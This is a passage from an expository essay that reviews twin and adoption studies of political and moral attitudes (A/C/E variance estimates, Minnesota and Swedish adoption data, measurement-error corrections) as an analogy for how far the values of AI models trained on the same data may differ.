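# What Variation in Human Moral Values Under a Shared Upbringing Reveals About Value Spread in Trained AI Agents

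## How researchers measure the effect of a shared upbringing

Children raised in the same home, by the same parents and under the same rules, often hold different moral and political values as adults. So do identical twins, who also share virtually all their DNA. Researchers in behavioural genetics compare relatives to find out where such differences come from. The field's first twin and adoption studies date from the 1920s and dealt with intelligence (Plomin, 2023, *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*). Later studies covered personality, politics and morals.

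A similar question now arises about artificial agents. A developer can train two language models, the kind of system behind a chatbot, on the same text with the same corrections. The two may still end up with different values, as two sisters raised in the same home may. For both people and models, the question is how different two agents' values can be when the same signals form them. Value spread is how far apart the values of separately formed agents are when the process that formed them was the same or similar.

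### Values, attitudes and moral judgements

Researchers have to decide what to ask people before they can measure how far apart their values are. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty fits this definition because it can matter at work, in sport and among strangers. People differ mostly in how they rank their values. In Schwartz's example, going to church promotes tradition and conformity but works against hedonism and self-direction, so someone who cares about all four has to trade them off.

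Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one deals with often), tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz's main questionnaire measures them with a list of 56 specific values, such as social justice. Respondents rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives.

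An attitude is narrower than a value. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. Surveys usually measure them by asking people whether they agree or disagree with statements, or by listing topics to which people answer yes, no or "?". Such lists are quick to fill in, and much of the twin research on politics relies on them.

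But people's attitudes are an unreliable guide to their underlying values. Schwartz describes a set of four survey questions that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists. When researchers replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, and the direction depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the main concern at the time. Presumably nobody's deepest values had changed. Ratings of values can also hide differences, because two people can give equality the same top rating with different things in mind. Hanel and colleagues report that when researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the UK to think of situations in which equality matters, some thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of abolishing racism.

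*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) defines moral judgements as evaluative judgements that people make in response to the violation of a moral norm. It sorts them into four kinds: how bad something is, whether an act is permissible or forbidden, whether it is morally wrong, and how much blame the agent deserves. Researchers typically describe a case and ask people one of these questions. The best-known case is the trolley dilemma, in which a train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one.

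The choice of question affects the results. In one study that Malle describes, people judged the theft of clothing worth $1,000. Whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner affected how bad they rated the theft, but not how morally wrong they rated it. People also give a different pattern of answers when asked whether they would throw the switch in a trolley dilemma than when asked whether doing so is permissible. An estimate of how much siblings differ morally therefore applies to the kind of question the study asked.

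### The twin model

Parents usually give their children both genes and a home, so a resemblance between parent and child does not show which one caused it. Comparing identical and fraternal twins helps separate the two. Twins of both kinds grow up in one home at the same time, but identical twins share virtually all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in some trait, the extra similarity points to genes.

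To measure the effect of a shared upbringing, researchers divide a trait's variance (the average squared distance of people's scores from the population mean) into three fractions that add up to 1. The genetic share, A, is associated with additive genetic differences, meaning effects of gene variants that sum. The shared environment share, C (for "common"), is associated with whatever makes people raised together alike, apart from genes. The unshared remainder, E, covers whatever makes even identical twins raised together differ, including chance and measurement error.

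An influence counts toward C if it makes siblings more alike and toward E if it makes them less alike, even if both siblings experienced it. *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2022) gives the example of divorce, which happens to both siblings but may affect each differently. If one child takes it hard and the other hardly minds, the divorce has made them less alike, so its effect counts toward E. C can therefore be low even when parents treat their children exactly alike and affect them a great deal.

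The data come as two correlations, one for each sort of twin. A correlation of 0 means that twins are no more alike than strangers, and a correlation of 1 means that one twin's score fixes the other's exactly. If the three sources of variance are independent and add up, the correlation equals the fraction of the variance that the twins have in common. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common:

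r(identical) = A + C

Fraternal twins have the home in common but only half the additive genetic variance:

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

Subtracting the fraternal equation from the identical one removes C and leaves A/2. Doubling the result gives the genetic share:

A = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal))

Taking this A away from r(identical) leaves the shared environment:

C = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

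And since the fractions sum to 1, whatever identical twins do not have in common is the remainder:

E = 1 − r(identical)

Suppose researchers ask thousands of twins how much they value tradition, and the scores correlate at 0.60 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. Then A is 2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.40, C is (2 × 0.40) − 0.60 = 0.20, and E is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

The algebra depends on several assumptions. Critics have mostly challenged the equal environments assumption, which holds that identical twins do not turn out more alike than fraternal twins just because their surroundings are more similar. If they do, r(identical) rises for non-genetic reasons, making A too high and C too low. Felson (2014), in *What can we learn from twin studies?*, reviewed 25 studies of the assumption and found violations in about 11 per cent of the tests, a little more than chance would produce. Felson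 then ran new tests with fuller measures of how similar the twins' surroundings were, and concluded that the assumption is probably not strictly true for most traits but that the resulting bias is probably modest.

By definition, A covers every route from genetic differences to differences in outcome, including those that run through other people. One common complaint misunderstands this, as Byrnes (2025) points out in *Heritability: Five Battles*. If a child's genes make the child strong-willed, and strong-willed children provoke stricter parenting, then the effects of that strictness belong in A.

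Genes that work in combination make the estimate of C too low. Fraternal twins share about half their varying genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of genes, so a trait that depends on particular pairs makes them much less alike than A/2 + C allows. With correlations of 0.50 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, the formulas give an A of 0.60 and a C of −0.10, but a share of variance can't be negative. Falconer, the geneticist the formula for A is named after, rejected it because it ignores such effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*. Choice of partner can make the estimate of C too high. When parents resemble each other genetically, their fraternal twins share more than half of the varying DNA, and the formulas count some genetic influence as C.

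Most of these difficulties don't affect E. Researchers calculate it from identical twins alone, so a mistake about what fraternal twins share doesn't change it. E is also the figure closest to value spread, since it measures how much identical twins raised in the same home still differ.

### Adopted siblings

Adoption lets researchers estimate C without algebra. Two unrelated children adopted by the same family share a home but are genetically no closer than strangers. A contributes nothing to their similarity, so the correlation between their scores is the estimate of C. Plomin calls this a direct test of shared environmental influence.

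Researchers have applied this test to IQ. In Plomin's account, seven small studies of adoptive siblings found an average correlation of 0.25, which matched an estimate from twins, but the siblings were children. In 1978 Scarr and Weinberg reported a correlation of −0.03 among 100 adoptive pairs aged 16 to 22, and two further studies of pairs past adolescence averaged −0.01. Any similarity in IQ that the shared home had produced in childhood had faded by early adulthood. An estimate of C should therefore state the age at which it was measured.

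Researchers can also check the twin and adoption methods against each other. *Beyond additive genetic effects* (2025) covers school performance among millions of pairs of Norwegian relatives. Identical twins correlated at about 0.85, fraternal twins at about 0.50 and adoptive siblings at about 0.15. The twin formula for C gives 2 × 0.50 − 0.85 = 0.15, which matches the correlation for adoptive siblings.

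Adoption studies have their own weaknesses. Agencies screen adoptive parents, so the homes in these studies differ less than homes in general, and the poorest homes are largely missing. This narrower range makes C come out smaller than it would in the whole population. Felson notes that agencies may also match children to families in ways that are not random.

Correlations are easy to misread as distances. Suppose the invented tradition scale has a standard deviation of 10 points and the scores follow a bell curve. The average gap between two people in a pair is then the average gap between strangers multiplied by √(1 − r):

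| Pair (invented figures) | Correlation | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | 0.60 | 7.1 |
| Fraternal twins raised together | 0.40 | 8.7 |
| Adoptive siblings | 0.20 | 10.1 |
| Strangers | 0 | 11.3 |

With a correlation of 0.60, these identical twins are still nearly two-thirds as far apart as strangers. Some of that gap is measurement error, because a person who fills in the same questionnaire twice will not give quite the same answers. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree. If the reliability of the tradition scale were 0.80, half of the E of 0.40 would be measurement error.

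### What the fractions leave out

Heritability, usually estimated by A, measures how much of the variation in a trait within a population goes with genetic differences, not how far genes build the trait. Genes build arms, but as Byrnes observes, people hardly vary in how many arms they have, and most of that variation comes from accidents, so the heritability of arm number is low. Block (1995) gives the reverse case in *How heritability misleads about race*. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because the difference between wearers and non-wearers went with a difference in chromosomes, even though no gene codes for earrings. The heritability fell once men started wearing them too. Block adds that heritability makes sense only for a population whose members differ, so it can't be calculated for one person's honesty.

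Twin studies analyse variation between people, so they cannot explain values that everyone holds. If every adult in a country condemned murder, the variance would be zero, and a twin study could not show whether the agreement came from genes, parents or the law. Similarly, if every family successfully teaches its children not to steal, the teaching adds nothing to C, because it does not make homes differ. A C near zero means that the ordinary differences between the homes in the sample did little to make siblings alike, though what all the homes had in common may have had a large effect.

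The fractions can also change when the average gap between identical twins does not. On the invented tradition scale, the total variance is 100, of which 40 is genetic, 20 comes from the shared environment and 40 is remainder. If every home began to treat tradition in the same way, the 20 would disappear. A and E would both rise to 0.50, and the correlation between identical twins would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, but the average gap between them would still be 7.1 points. Studying value spread therefore requires looking at the size of the variance as well as the fractions.

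All such figures describe one population at one time. Plomin often cautions that they describe "what is" and do not predict "what could be". A new way of raising children could have large effects that no existing twin study would reveal. In 1974 the biologist Richard Lewontin made a more radical criticism, arguing that genes and environments interact so thoroughly that dividing the variance between them tells us little about causes. Most philosophers of biology agree with him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His criticism weakens estimates of A more than estimates of E, because however genes and homes combine, researchers can still observe how much identical twins raised together differ.

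With those limits in mind, the field's best-known generalisations are less sweeping than they sound. Eric Turkheimer, in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), put them as follows, in slightly different words:

- All human behavioural traits are heritable.
- Growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes have.
- Much of the variation in complex behaviour goes with neither genes nor families.

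Byrnes's rule of thumb for adults in rich countries is that about half the variance is associated with genes, about half is a remainder that siblings raised together don't share, and the part associated with shared upbringing (C) is close to zero. He admits this is a gross simplification. Exceptions include party and religious affiliation.

Turkheimer did not think the laws showed that nature matters more than nurture. He argued that genes look like the more systematic cause partly because geneticists can study identical twins. Nobody has ever found "identical environmental twins", unrelated people who lived through the same experiences moment by moment. If such pairs existed, researchers could measure the total effect of environment just as precisely. He was certain, though, that because traits are heritable, a likeness between parents and their biological children is not by itself evidence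 of the effect of upbringing. Devout parents with devout children may have taught them devotion, passed on genes that incline people to it, or both.

### The terms of AI training

A language model is a neural network with a fixed layout of calculations, called its architecture, and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then uses examples, comparisons or rewards to shape how it behaves. A training run is one execution of a training procedure from start to finish, and it produces one set of weights. A number called the random seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer who changes only the seed gets a second model from the same formative process. Even with the same seed, tiny rounding differences in the hardware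 can make two runs diverge.

As a working guess, human genes correspond to an AI agent's architecture and reward function, which is the rule or brain circuitry that determines which outcomes count as good for a learner and so steers what it learns to want. Upbringing corresponds to the training data and feedback, and the unshared remainder corresponds to the seed and chance. Two training runs that differ only in their seed are then like identical twins raised together, and models with different architectures and reward functions that learn from the same data and feedback are like adoptive siblings. Any of these three matches could be wrong. For example, an architecture might constrain a model's values far less than a genome constrains a child's.

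## Political attitudes of twins and adopted children

Psychologists and geneticists began comparing the political attitudes of twins in the 1970s, and political scientists have since taken up the method. Twin samples now include thousands of pairs. Adoption studies of politics are fewer, but they show parents' influence more directly and sometimes find more of it than twin studies do.

### Twelve thousand pairs of twins

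In 2014 Hatemi and colleagues pooled nine twin studies from four decades, with more than 12,000 pairs. The twins came from Australia, Denmark, Hungary, Sweden and the US, according to ScienceNordic's *Political colour is half genetic*. The studies used different questionnaires, which gave the researchers 19 measures of political ideology.

Several of these were versions of a conservatism scale that Wilson and Patterson introduced in 1968. According to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015), respondents read 50 catchphrases, such as "Living together", and circle yes, no or "?" for each. Wilson and Patterson kept the phrases short to provoke an emotional reaction. A later 28-item version covers topics including the death penalty, school prayer, nuclear power, segregation and capitalism.

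Each respondent gets one total score, so two people can get the same score, one because of their answers on religion and the other because of their answers on economics. Researchers have also usually counted a "?" answer as halfway between yes and no. Schwabe and colleagues doubt this, since someone may circle "?" because they don't care, or because they don't know what "busing" means.

Averaged over all samples and measures, the genetic share (A) was 0.40, the shared environment (C) was 0.18 and the unshared remainder (E) was 0.42. Genes played a part in every measure except a question that used the words "Left–Right". The team also searched for individual gene variants associated with ideology and found none that passed the statistical threshold, as one would expect if thousands of variants each had a tiny effect.

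Robert Klemmensen, one of the researchers, told ScienceNordic that the team was shocked by how similar the results were across countries. The Danish twins were between 20 and 40 and the Minnesotan twins were in their fifties, yet the estimates for the two groups were almost identical.

Results from single studies vary more. Schwabe and colleagues list several studies that used the conservatism scale. In a large Australian sample, the correlation between identical twins' scores was 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. A study of twins and their relatives in Virginia estimated heritability at 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women.

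The influence of genetic differences also depends on the political trait. *The Integration of Genetic and Environmental Approaches to Political Science* (Fazekas and Hatemi, 2014) describes a review that sorted all the twin and family studies of politics from 1974 to 2012 into 26 domains. Genetic differences accounted for a good part of the variation in ideology, authoritarianism, political knowledge and trust, but hardly any of the variation in party identification, sense of duty or ethnocentrism. Experience seems to affect which party someone supports much more than it affects how conservative they are.

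Homes appear to influence people's politics more than their temperament. The shared environment estimate of 0.18 is higher than what twin researchers find for personality. *Missing compared to what?* quotes Eaves and colleagues, who studied traits such as extraversion and neuroticism and found "no trace of a shared environmental component" in the resemblance between twins.

### From correlations to distances

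To see what these fractions mean for value spread, it helps to turn them into distances. Suppose attitude scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the scores of the two people in a pair correlate at r. The difference between their scores then also follows a bell curve, centred on zero, with variance 2σ²(1 − r). The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is its standard deviation multiplied by √(2/π). This gives:

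average gap = 2σ√((1 − r)/π)

The pooled estimates imply correlations of 0.58 for identical twins raised together (A + C), 0.38 for fraternal twins raised together (A/2 + C), 0.18 for unrelated children raised in one home (C), and 0.40 for identical twins raised in separate, unrelated homes (A).

The last column of the table gives the proportion of pairs in which one person is left of the population's midpoint and the other is right of it. If scores follow a bell curve, this proportion is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the two people's scores.

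| Pair | Correlation | Average gap | Compared with strangers | On opposite sides of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0 | 1.13σ | 100% | 50% |
| Unrelated children, one home | 0.18 | 1.02σ | 91% | 44% |
| Fraternal twins, one home | 0.38 | 0.89σ | 79% | 38% |
| Identical twins, separate homes | 0.40 | 0.87σ | 77% | 37% |
| Identical twins, one home | 0.58 | 0.73σ | 65% | 30% |

On these figures, upbringing alone does little to make two people's politics more alike. The shared environment accounts for 18 per cent of the variance, so unrelated children raised in the same home have a correlation of about 0.18. The typical gap between two people's views is proportional to the square root of 1 − r, where r is their correlation, so these children end up only 9 per cent closer than strangers. A pair would need a correlation of 0.75 to be half as far apart as strangers.

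Having the same genes makes people more politically alike than having the same upbringing does, but in three out of ten pairs of identical twins raised together, the twins still fall on opposite sides of the political midpoint.

The table is based on the assumptions that adopted children's attitudes vary as much as everyone else's and that the effects of genes and homes add together. It also shows an average over 19 measures. For party identification, where genes hardly matter, unrelated children from one home could be almost as similar as identical twins.

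The unit, σ, is the spread of attitudes within the sampled populations, so on a question where nearly everyone agrees, siblings will give similar answers even if the correlation between them is zero.

Measurement error widens all the gaps. One 27-item version of the conservatism scale had a reliability of 0.81, based on how closely answers to its items correlated. If that figure applied to the whole pool, dividing each correlation by it would give the correlation between people's true attitudes. Identical twins would then correlate at 0.72, and the average gap between them would fall to 0.60 of a standard deviation of true scores. Unrelated children from one home would correlate at only 0.22, and their average gap would still be 1.00 standard deviation. Measurement error therefore explains part of the difference between identical twins, but correcting for it adds very little to the estimated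 effect of a shared home.

### Adoptive families in Minnesota

The table's figure for unrelated children is estimated from twin data using the twin model. Studies of adoptive families can test whether it is about right.

*Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby, Giannelis, Ludeke and colleagues, 2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were all over 30. The children's age matters because earlier research had not established whether parents' influence on political attitudes lasts beyond adolescence.

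The families belong to a long-running Minnesota study of siblings. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) uses data from more than 300 of them and describes the sample in detail. Researchers recruited the families between 1998 and 2003, when the children were about 15. They asked about politics in a follow-up that began in 2017, when the children were in their early thirties and their parents were about 64. The adopted children had joined their families before age two, and about three-quarters of those in the 2024 paper's sample were born in South Korea.

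Both generations answered the same questions. One asked people to place themselves on a five-point scale from "extremely conservative" to "extremely liberal". Others formed longer scales:

- **Authoritarianism** (12 items), for example whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn.
- **Egalitarianism** (8 items), for example whether the country would have fewer problems if wealth were more equal.
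- **Social liberalism** (11 items), for example whether marijuana should be legal.
- **Fiscal conservatism** (6 items), for example whether the government spends too little on Social Security, with the scoring reversed.
- **Religiousness** (9 items), mostly about how often people take part in religious activities.

Willoughby and colleagues analysed seven attitudes. For most of them, they found that mothers and fathers both influenced their children's adult attitudes through genes and by other means. The genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effects of the home that parents provided were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism. So parents can influence how left-wing or right-wing their children are at 30, even if the children are adopted.

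Religiousness was among the most heritable of these attitudes. It is different from religious affiliation, which is a standard example of something children get from their homes. A child raised as a Lutheran may remain one for life because the family was Lutheran, but how often that person goes to church as an adult depends more on temperament.

These seven results are not independent. Edwards and colleagues report that political orientation and egalitarianism correlate at 0.73, so a large effect of parents on one would usually come with a large effect on the other. Religiousness correlates with egalitarianism at only −0.28, so the contrast between those two is more informative.

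The sample is also small for this kind of work. Edwards and colleagues had complete data for 131 biologically unrelated pairs raised in the same home, of which 96 were two adopted siblings and 35 were one adopted and one biological child. If a sample of this size gave a correlation of 0.18, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.34. With the sibling data alone, researchers could hardly distinguish a negligible effect of the home from one twice the size of the twin estimate. Comparing children with their parents as well, as Willoughby and colleagues did, gives more information from the same families.

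In adoption studies, some genetic resemblance can also look like an effect of the home if agencies place children with parents who resemble their biological parents. Other researchers have tested for such placement in the Minnesota families with polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many gene variants to predict a trait. Edwards and colleagues cite a separate 2021 paper led by Willoughby, which found that adopted children's scores did not correlate significantly with those of their adoptive parents. In 2023 Beauchamp and colleagues compared the children's scores with a wide range of family characteristics. They found no link for the Korean-born children, whose adoptive parents had little information about them, but found one for the children of European ancestry. Placement was therefore close to random for most of the adoptees, though probably not for all.

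The Minnesota data also suggest one way genes might make siblings differ politically. Among siblings from the same family, those with higher IQs tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian, even after Edwards and colleagues controlled for education and income. Polygenic scores for cognitive performance and education showed the same pattern. Siblings who hear the same arguments at home may therefore form different opinions partly because they differ in cognitive ability.

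### Voters and candidates in Sweden

The Minnesota researchers had to infer the influence of adopted children's biological parents by comparing two kinds of family. Swedish population registers identify both the biological and the adoptive parents, so researchers there can observe the influence of each set on the same child.

*Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting* (Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson, 2014) used records of who had voted. Adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did, and the two influences were about equally strong. The adoptive parents' education also predicted whether the child voted, even though they had no genetic link to the child.

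A later study, *It Runs in the Family* (Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren, 2017), looked at a much rarer act, standing for office. It recorded who had been a candidate at local, county or national level in any of ten Swedish elections between 1982 and 2014. Fewer than 1 per cent of voters stand in a typical election, so the study needed very large samples. It covered about 10,000 adoptees born between 1960 and 1980, and about two million people of the same ages raised by their biological parents.

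The method uses two equations. The first applies to people who were not adopted:

chance of standing = β₀ + β₁ × (parent stood)

Here "parent stood" is 1 if the parent was ever a candidate and 0 if not, so β₁ is the difference that having a candidate for a parent makes. For adoptees, the second equation divides that difference in two:

chance of standing = α₀ + α₁ × (biological parent stood) + α₂ × (adoptive parent stood)

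The coefficient α₁ captures everything before birth, including genes and, for the mother, conditions in the womb. α₂ captures what happens after birth. If adoptive families work like other families, α₁ and α₂ should add up to β₁.

Having a parent who had been a political candidate more than doubled a person's chance of becoming one. Among adoptees, biological and adoptive parents each accounted for about half of this effect. Intelligence and leadership qualities, which the Swedish army had measured in its conscripts, could not explain the part of the effect that comes before birth. The children's education did not explain the adoptive parents' part either. The strong link between adoptive mothers and their daughters suggests that some daughters were following their mothers' example.

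Even if having a parent who stood for office doubles a child's chance of standing, most candidates' children may never do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 per cent of people without a candidate in the family ever stand for office and 7 per cent of candidates' children do. Then β₁ is 0.04, and an adoptive parent's example adds about two percentage points. That effect would be worth knowing about for a political party, but 93 per cent of candidates' children would still never stand.

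The design assumes that adoptees don't know about their biological parents' political careers, and that placement is random or depends only on things the researchers can control for. In Sweden, most of the children joined their adoptive families between 3 and 12 months of age, and few later asked for information about their birth parents. Social workers probably matched some children to similar families, which would exaggerate the effects. Oskarsson and colleagues judged these departures from the assumptions too minor to change their main findings.

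People with the same values may differ in how willing they are to vote or stand for office, and a daughter who follows her mother into politics might join a rival party. So although the Swedish studies show that parents' conduct has a lasting effect on their children, the Minnesota study is the better guide to how much the children end up agreeing with their parents.

### Why adoption studies can find more parental influence

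Some twin studies find that the shared home has no effect on certain political attitudes. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, studied 708 pairs of Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71. They measured right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for tradition and strong authority) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups to rank above others). Their best model included a shared-environment effect for authoritarianism but not for social dominance. The social dominance result could mean that parents don't influence whether their children believe in group hierarchy, which would be hard to reconcile with the Minnesota results on egalitarianism.

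Part of the explanation is statistical. Twin researchers often fit several models and prefer the simplest one that accounts for the data, so they drop C when the sample is too small to distinguish it from zero. Fazekas and Hatemi give an example from a study of political participation in Denmark and the US, where identical twins correlated at 0.51 and fraternal twins at 0.32. The estimate of C was 0.12, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.29. A researcher who dropped C from that model would report no shared environment, although the data were also compatible with a substantial one.

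Twin studies and adoption studies also often report different quantities. Suppose 40 per cent of children copy their parents' attitude and the rest form their own independently. The correlation between parent and child is then 0.40. But two siblings both copy their parents in only 16 per cent of families (0.40 × 0.40), so the correlation between siblings, which C measures, is 0.16. An adoption study that compares parents with children would report 0.40 and a twin study would report 0.16, so parents would seem more than twice as influential in the adoption study.

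The same holds with two parents who don't entirely agree. If their attitudes correlate at 0.65 and both influence the child equally, a correlation of 0.39 between adopted children and each parent would imply a C of 0.18. So a fairly strong resemblance between adoptive parents and their children is compatible with the small C in the pooled twin data, and with adoptive siblings whose attitudes differ nearly as much as those of strangers.

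A third reason is that the twin model can count an effect of the home as genetic. For example, political talk at dinner might turn children with one genetic disposition to the left but have no effect on other children. Identical twins in such a home share both the talk and the disposition, so they react alike. Fraternal twins share the talk but, on average, only half of the relevant genetic variation. The effect therefore adds half as much similarity between fraternal twins as between identical twins, and in the model this pattern is attributed to A.

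Cesarini and colleagues found such an effect in adoption data that cover both biological and adoptive parents. The adoptive home made more difference to whether adoptees voted if their biological mothers were nonvoters. A twin study of the same people would have counted some of the home's influence as genetic.

Other features of twin studies raise the estimate of C. Twins are the same age and pass through school and adolescence together, so they may share influences that other siblings don't. In biological families, genes and upbringing also tend to push children toward the same attitudes. For example, egalitarian parents pass on whatever genes incline people to equality and also argue for it at home. This correlation between genes and upbringing makes both kinds of twins more alike, so the twin model counts it as C. It is largely absent when children are placed at random. Fazekas and Hatemi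 concluded that the correlation had little effect on estimates for most political traits, whereas Willoughby and colleagues found that it contributed significantly. Because some biases in twin studies raise C and others lower it, adoption studies need not find more parental influence than twin studies.

### Objections to the estimates

**Unequal treatment of identical twins.** If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the equal environments assumption may fail. Fazekas and Hatemi cite several studies that tested this assumption for political traits and found that where identical twins did have more similar family surroundings, this did not affect the estimates. Felson's tests, which also covered many other traits, did not rule out a modest bias.

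Twins raised apart offer another check, since no parent could treat both of them alike. *Intersection of Behavioral Genetics and Political Science* describes the findings of a Minnesota study of more than 100 such identical pairs as strikingly similar to those from twins raised together. The study's heritability estimate for scores on the 28-item conservatism scale was 0.56. Critics reply that most of these twins grew up knowing about each other and had been in contact, which could have made them more alike. The study is therefore weaker evidence than a study of fully separated twins would be.

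The objection matters less for value spread than for heritability. Fraternal twins share a home, so their correlation of 0.38 must already include any effect of the home that makes them alike. Even if the home explained all of that correlation and genes none of it, two children from one home would still be 0.89σ apart on average, or 79 per cent as far apart as strangers. Correcting for measurement error, at the same reliability of 0.81, would lower the figure to 73 per cent. This limit on how alike an ordinary shared upbringing makes people does not depend on the twin model's estimates of genetic influence.

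People tend to marry those who share their politics. Fazekas and Hatemi report correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 between spouses' ideologies, while the basic twin model assumes zero. If ideology is partly genetic, this resemblance makes the estimate of C too high.

The bias from partner choice could in principle account for the entire shared-environment estimate in the pooled twin data. In an extreme case, the home has no effect, A is 0.58, and couples have chosen each other by ideology for many generations, with a correlation of 0.65. Partners' genetic values would then correlate at about 0.65 × 0.58 = 0.38. The correlation between fraternal twins would rise from 0.29 to 0.29 × 1.38 = 0.40, slightly more than the 0.38 that the pooled estimates imply.

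People's tendency to choose partners with similar political views probably accounts for some of the apparent effect of a shared upbringing. But couples may also be alike because they met at the same church or have influenced each other since, and neither makes them genetically similar in the way that choosing a like-minded partner would. To separate these explanations, researchers have added other relatives to the twin model. Hatemi and colleagues (2010) added parents and non-twin siblings, and Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) did the same with 1,440 German families in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*. According to Fazekas and Hatemi, models that allow for partner choice attribute even more of the variation in political attitudes to genes than the basic twin model does.

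The adoption studies are the best reason not to reduce C to zero. Adoptive parents can't pass on genes to an adopted child, however similar they are to each other, so the parental influence that Willoughby and colleagues found can't be a by-product of whom people marry. A C of 0.18 is plausibly somewhat too high for ideology in general. If the true figure were 0.10, unrelated children from one home would be 1.07σ apart instead of 1.02σ, so even a large change in C changes the distance only slightly.

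Lewontin objected that genes and environments interact too closely to be separated, and in politics they sometimes do interact. Fazekas and Hatemi describe a study of twins who had been through a financial crisis, a divorce or the loss of a job in the past year. In most of these groups, genetic influence on attitudes to capitalism and socialism nearly disappeared. But among those who had lost their jobs, genetic influence on attitudes to property tax increased. An estimate of 0.40 for genetic influence is an average over people in very different circumstances, and it could shift in a recession.

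Such interactions are hard to establish because they can appear or disappear with the wording of a questionnaire. Schwabe and colleagues give the example of changing "Do you like peanut butter?" to "Do you like peanut butter very much?" Fewer people say yes to the second question, which changes the shape of the distribution of scores and can create or hide an interaction even though nobody's taste has changed. The researchers developed a statistical method that avoids this problem by modeling the answers to each question. Whatever the interactions turn out to be, they don't change the observed distance between two people from the same home.

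Adoptive homes differ less from one another than homes in general do, which lowers the estimate of C, the shared-environment component. In Sweden, for instance, the adoptive parents were older, better educated and more often in white-collar jobs than the birth parents.

The narrow range of adoptive homes can lead researchers to underestimate C, but it doesn't affect how far apart children from the same home end up. Suppose the total population variance is 100, with 40 from genes, 18 from homes and 42 left over, and that adoptive homes produce only half the usual variance from homes. The part from homes falls to 9 and the total to 91, so adoptive siblings would correlate at 9/91, or 0.10, instead of 0.18. The average gap between strangers would shrink, but the gap between adoptive siblings would stay the same, because it depends only on the 82 points of variance they don't share.

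Comparisons between parents and children are less affected by this problem. The Swedish equations estimate how much a child's chance of standing for office changes when a parent has stood, and that difference need not shrink just because fewer adoptive parents are poor. α₁ and α₂ also added up to roughly the figure for ordinary families, which suggests that adoptive homes were not very unusual in the respects that mattered. But no check of this kind can show the effect of homes that hardly appear in the data, such as those of applicants the agencies turned down.

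## Why identical twins raised together still differ

Identical twins raised in one home are the closest human counterpart to training the same model twice. In the pooled political data, the unshared remainder (E) was 0.42 of the variance, but that figure has several sources. Besides measurement error, Byrnes lists luck, such as one twin happening to make a friend who leads them to a good job and a spouse. He also lists biology, including randomness in how a body develops and the roughly 360 new mutations that separate an average pair of identical twins.

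Part of the measured difference between twins is measurement error, which researchers have to subtract before they can say how much the twins actually differ.

### Correcting for unreliable answers

The standard correction goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Suppose each twin's score is a true score plus an error, and one twin's error has nothing to do with the other's. The errors then spread the scores out, but they don't make the twins' scores rise and fall together. Reliability is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from true differences, so the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. For two measures with different reliabilities, Spearman's formula is:

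r(true) = r(observed) / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Twins fill in the same questionnaire, so this normally comes down to dividing by a single reliability.

Short questionnaires need the largest corrections. In their 2025 study of German twin families, Kandler and colleagues measured authoritarianism with four questions, which had a reliability of 0.59. Suppose identical twins correlated at 0.45 on such a scale. The corrected correlation would be 0.45 / 0.59 = 0.76, and E would fall from 0.55 to 0.24. Measurement error would account for about three-quarters of the original 0.55.

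The result depends on the reliability figure, which could be too low or too high. The 0.59 measures how well answers to the four questions agree with one another, but even careful answers can differ when the questions cover different sides of authoritarianism. If the true reliability were 0.70, the corrected correlation would be 0.64 and E would be 0.36. Moods can instead make the scale look more reliable than it is. Someone who is irritable that day may answer all four questions more harshly, so the answers agree even though the irritation will be gone by next week.

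### Asking people who know the twins

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by also asking other people about the twins. In *The Structure and Sources of Right-wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Bell and Riemann (2016) did this for two scales that psychologists often use to study political attitudes.

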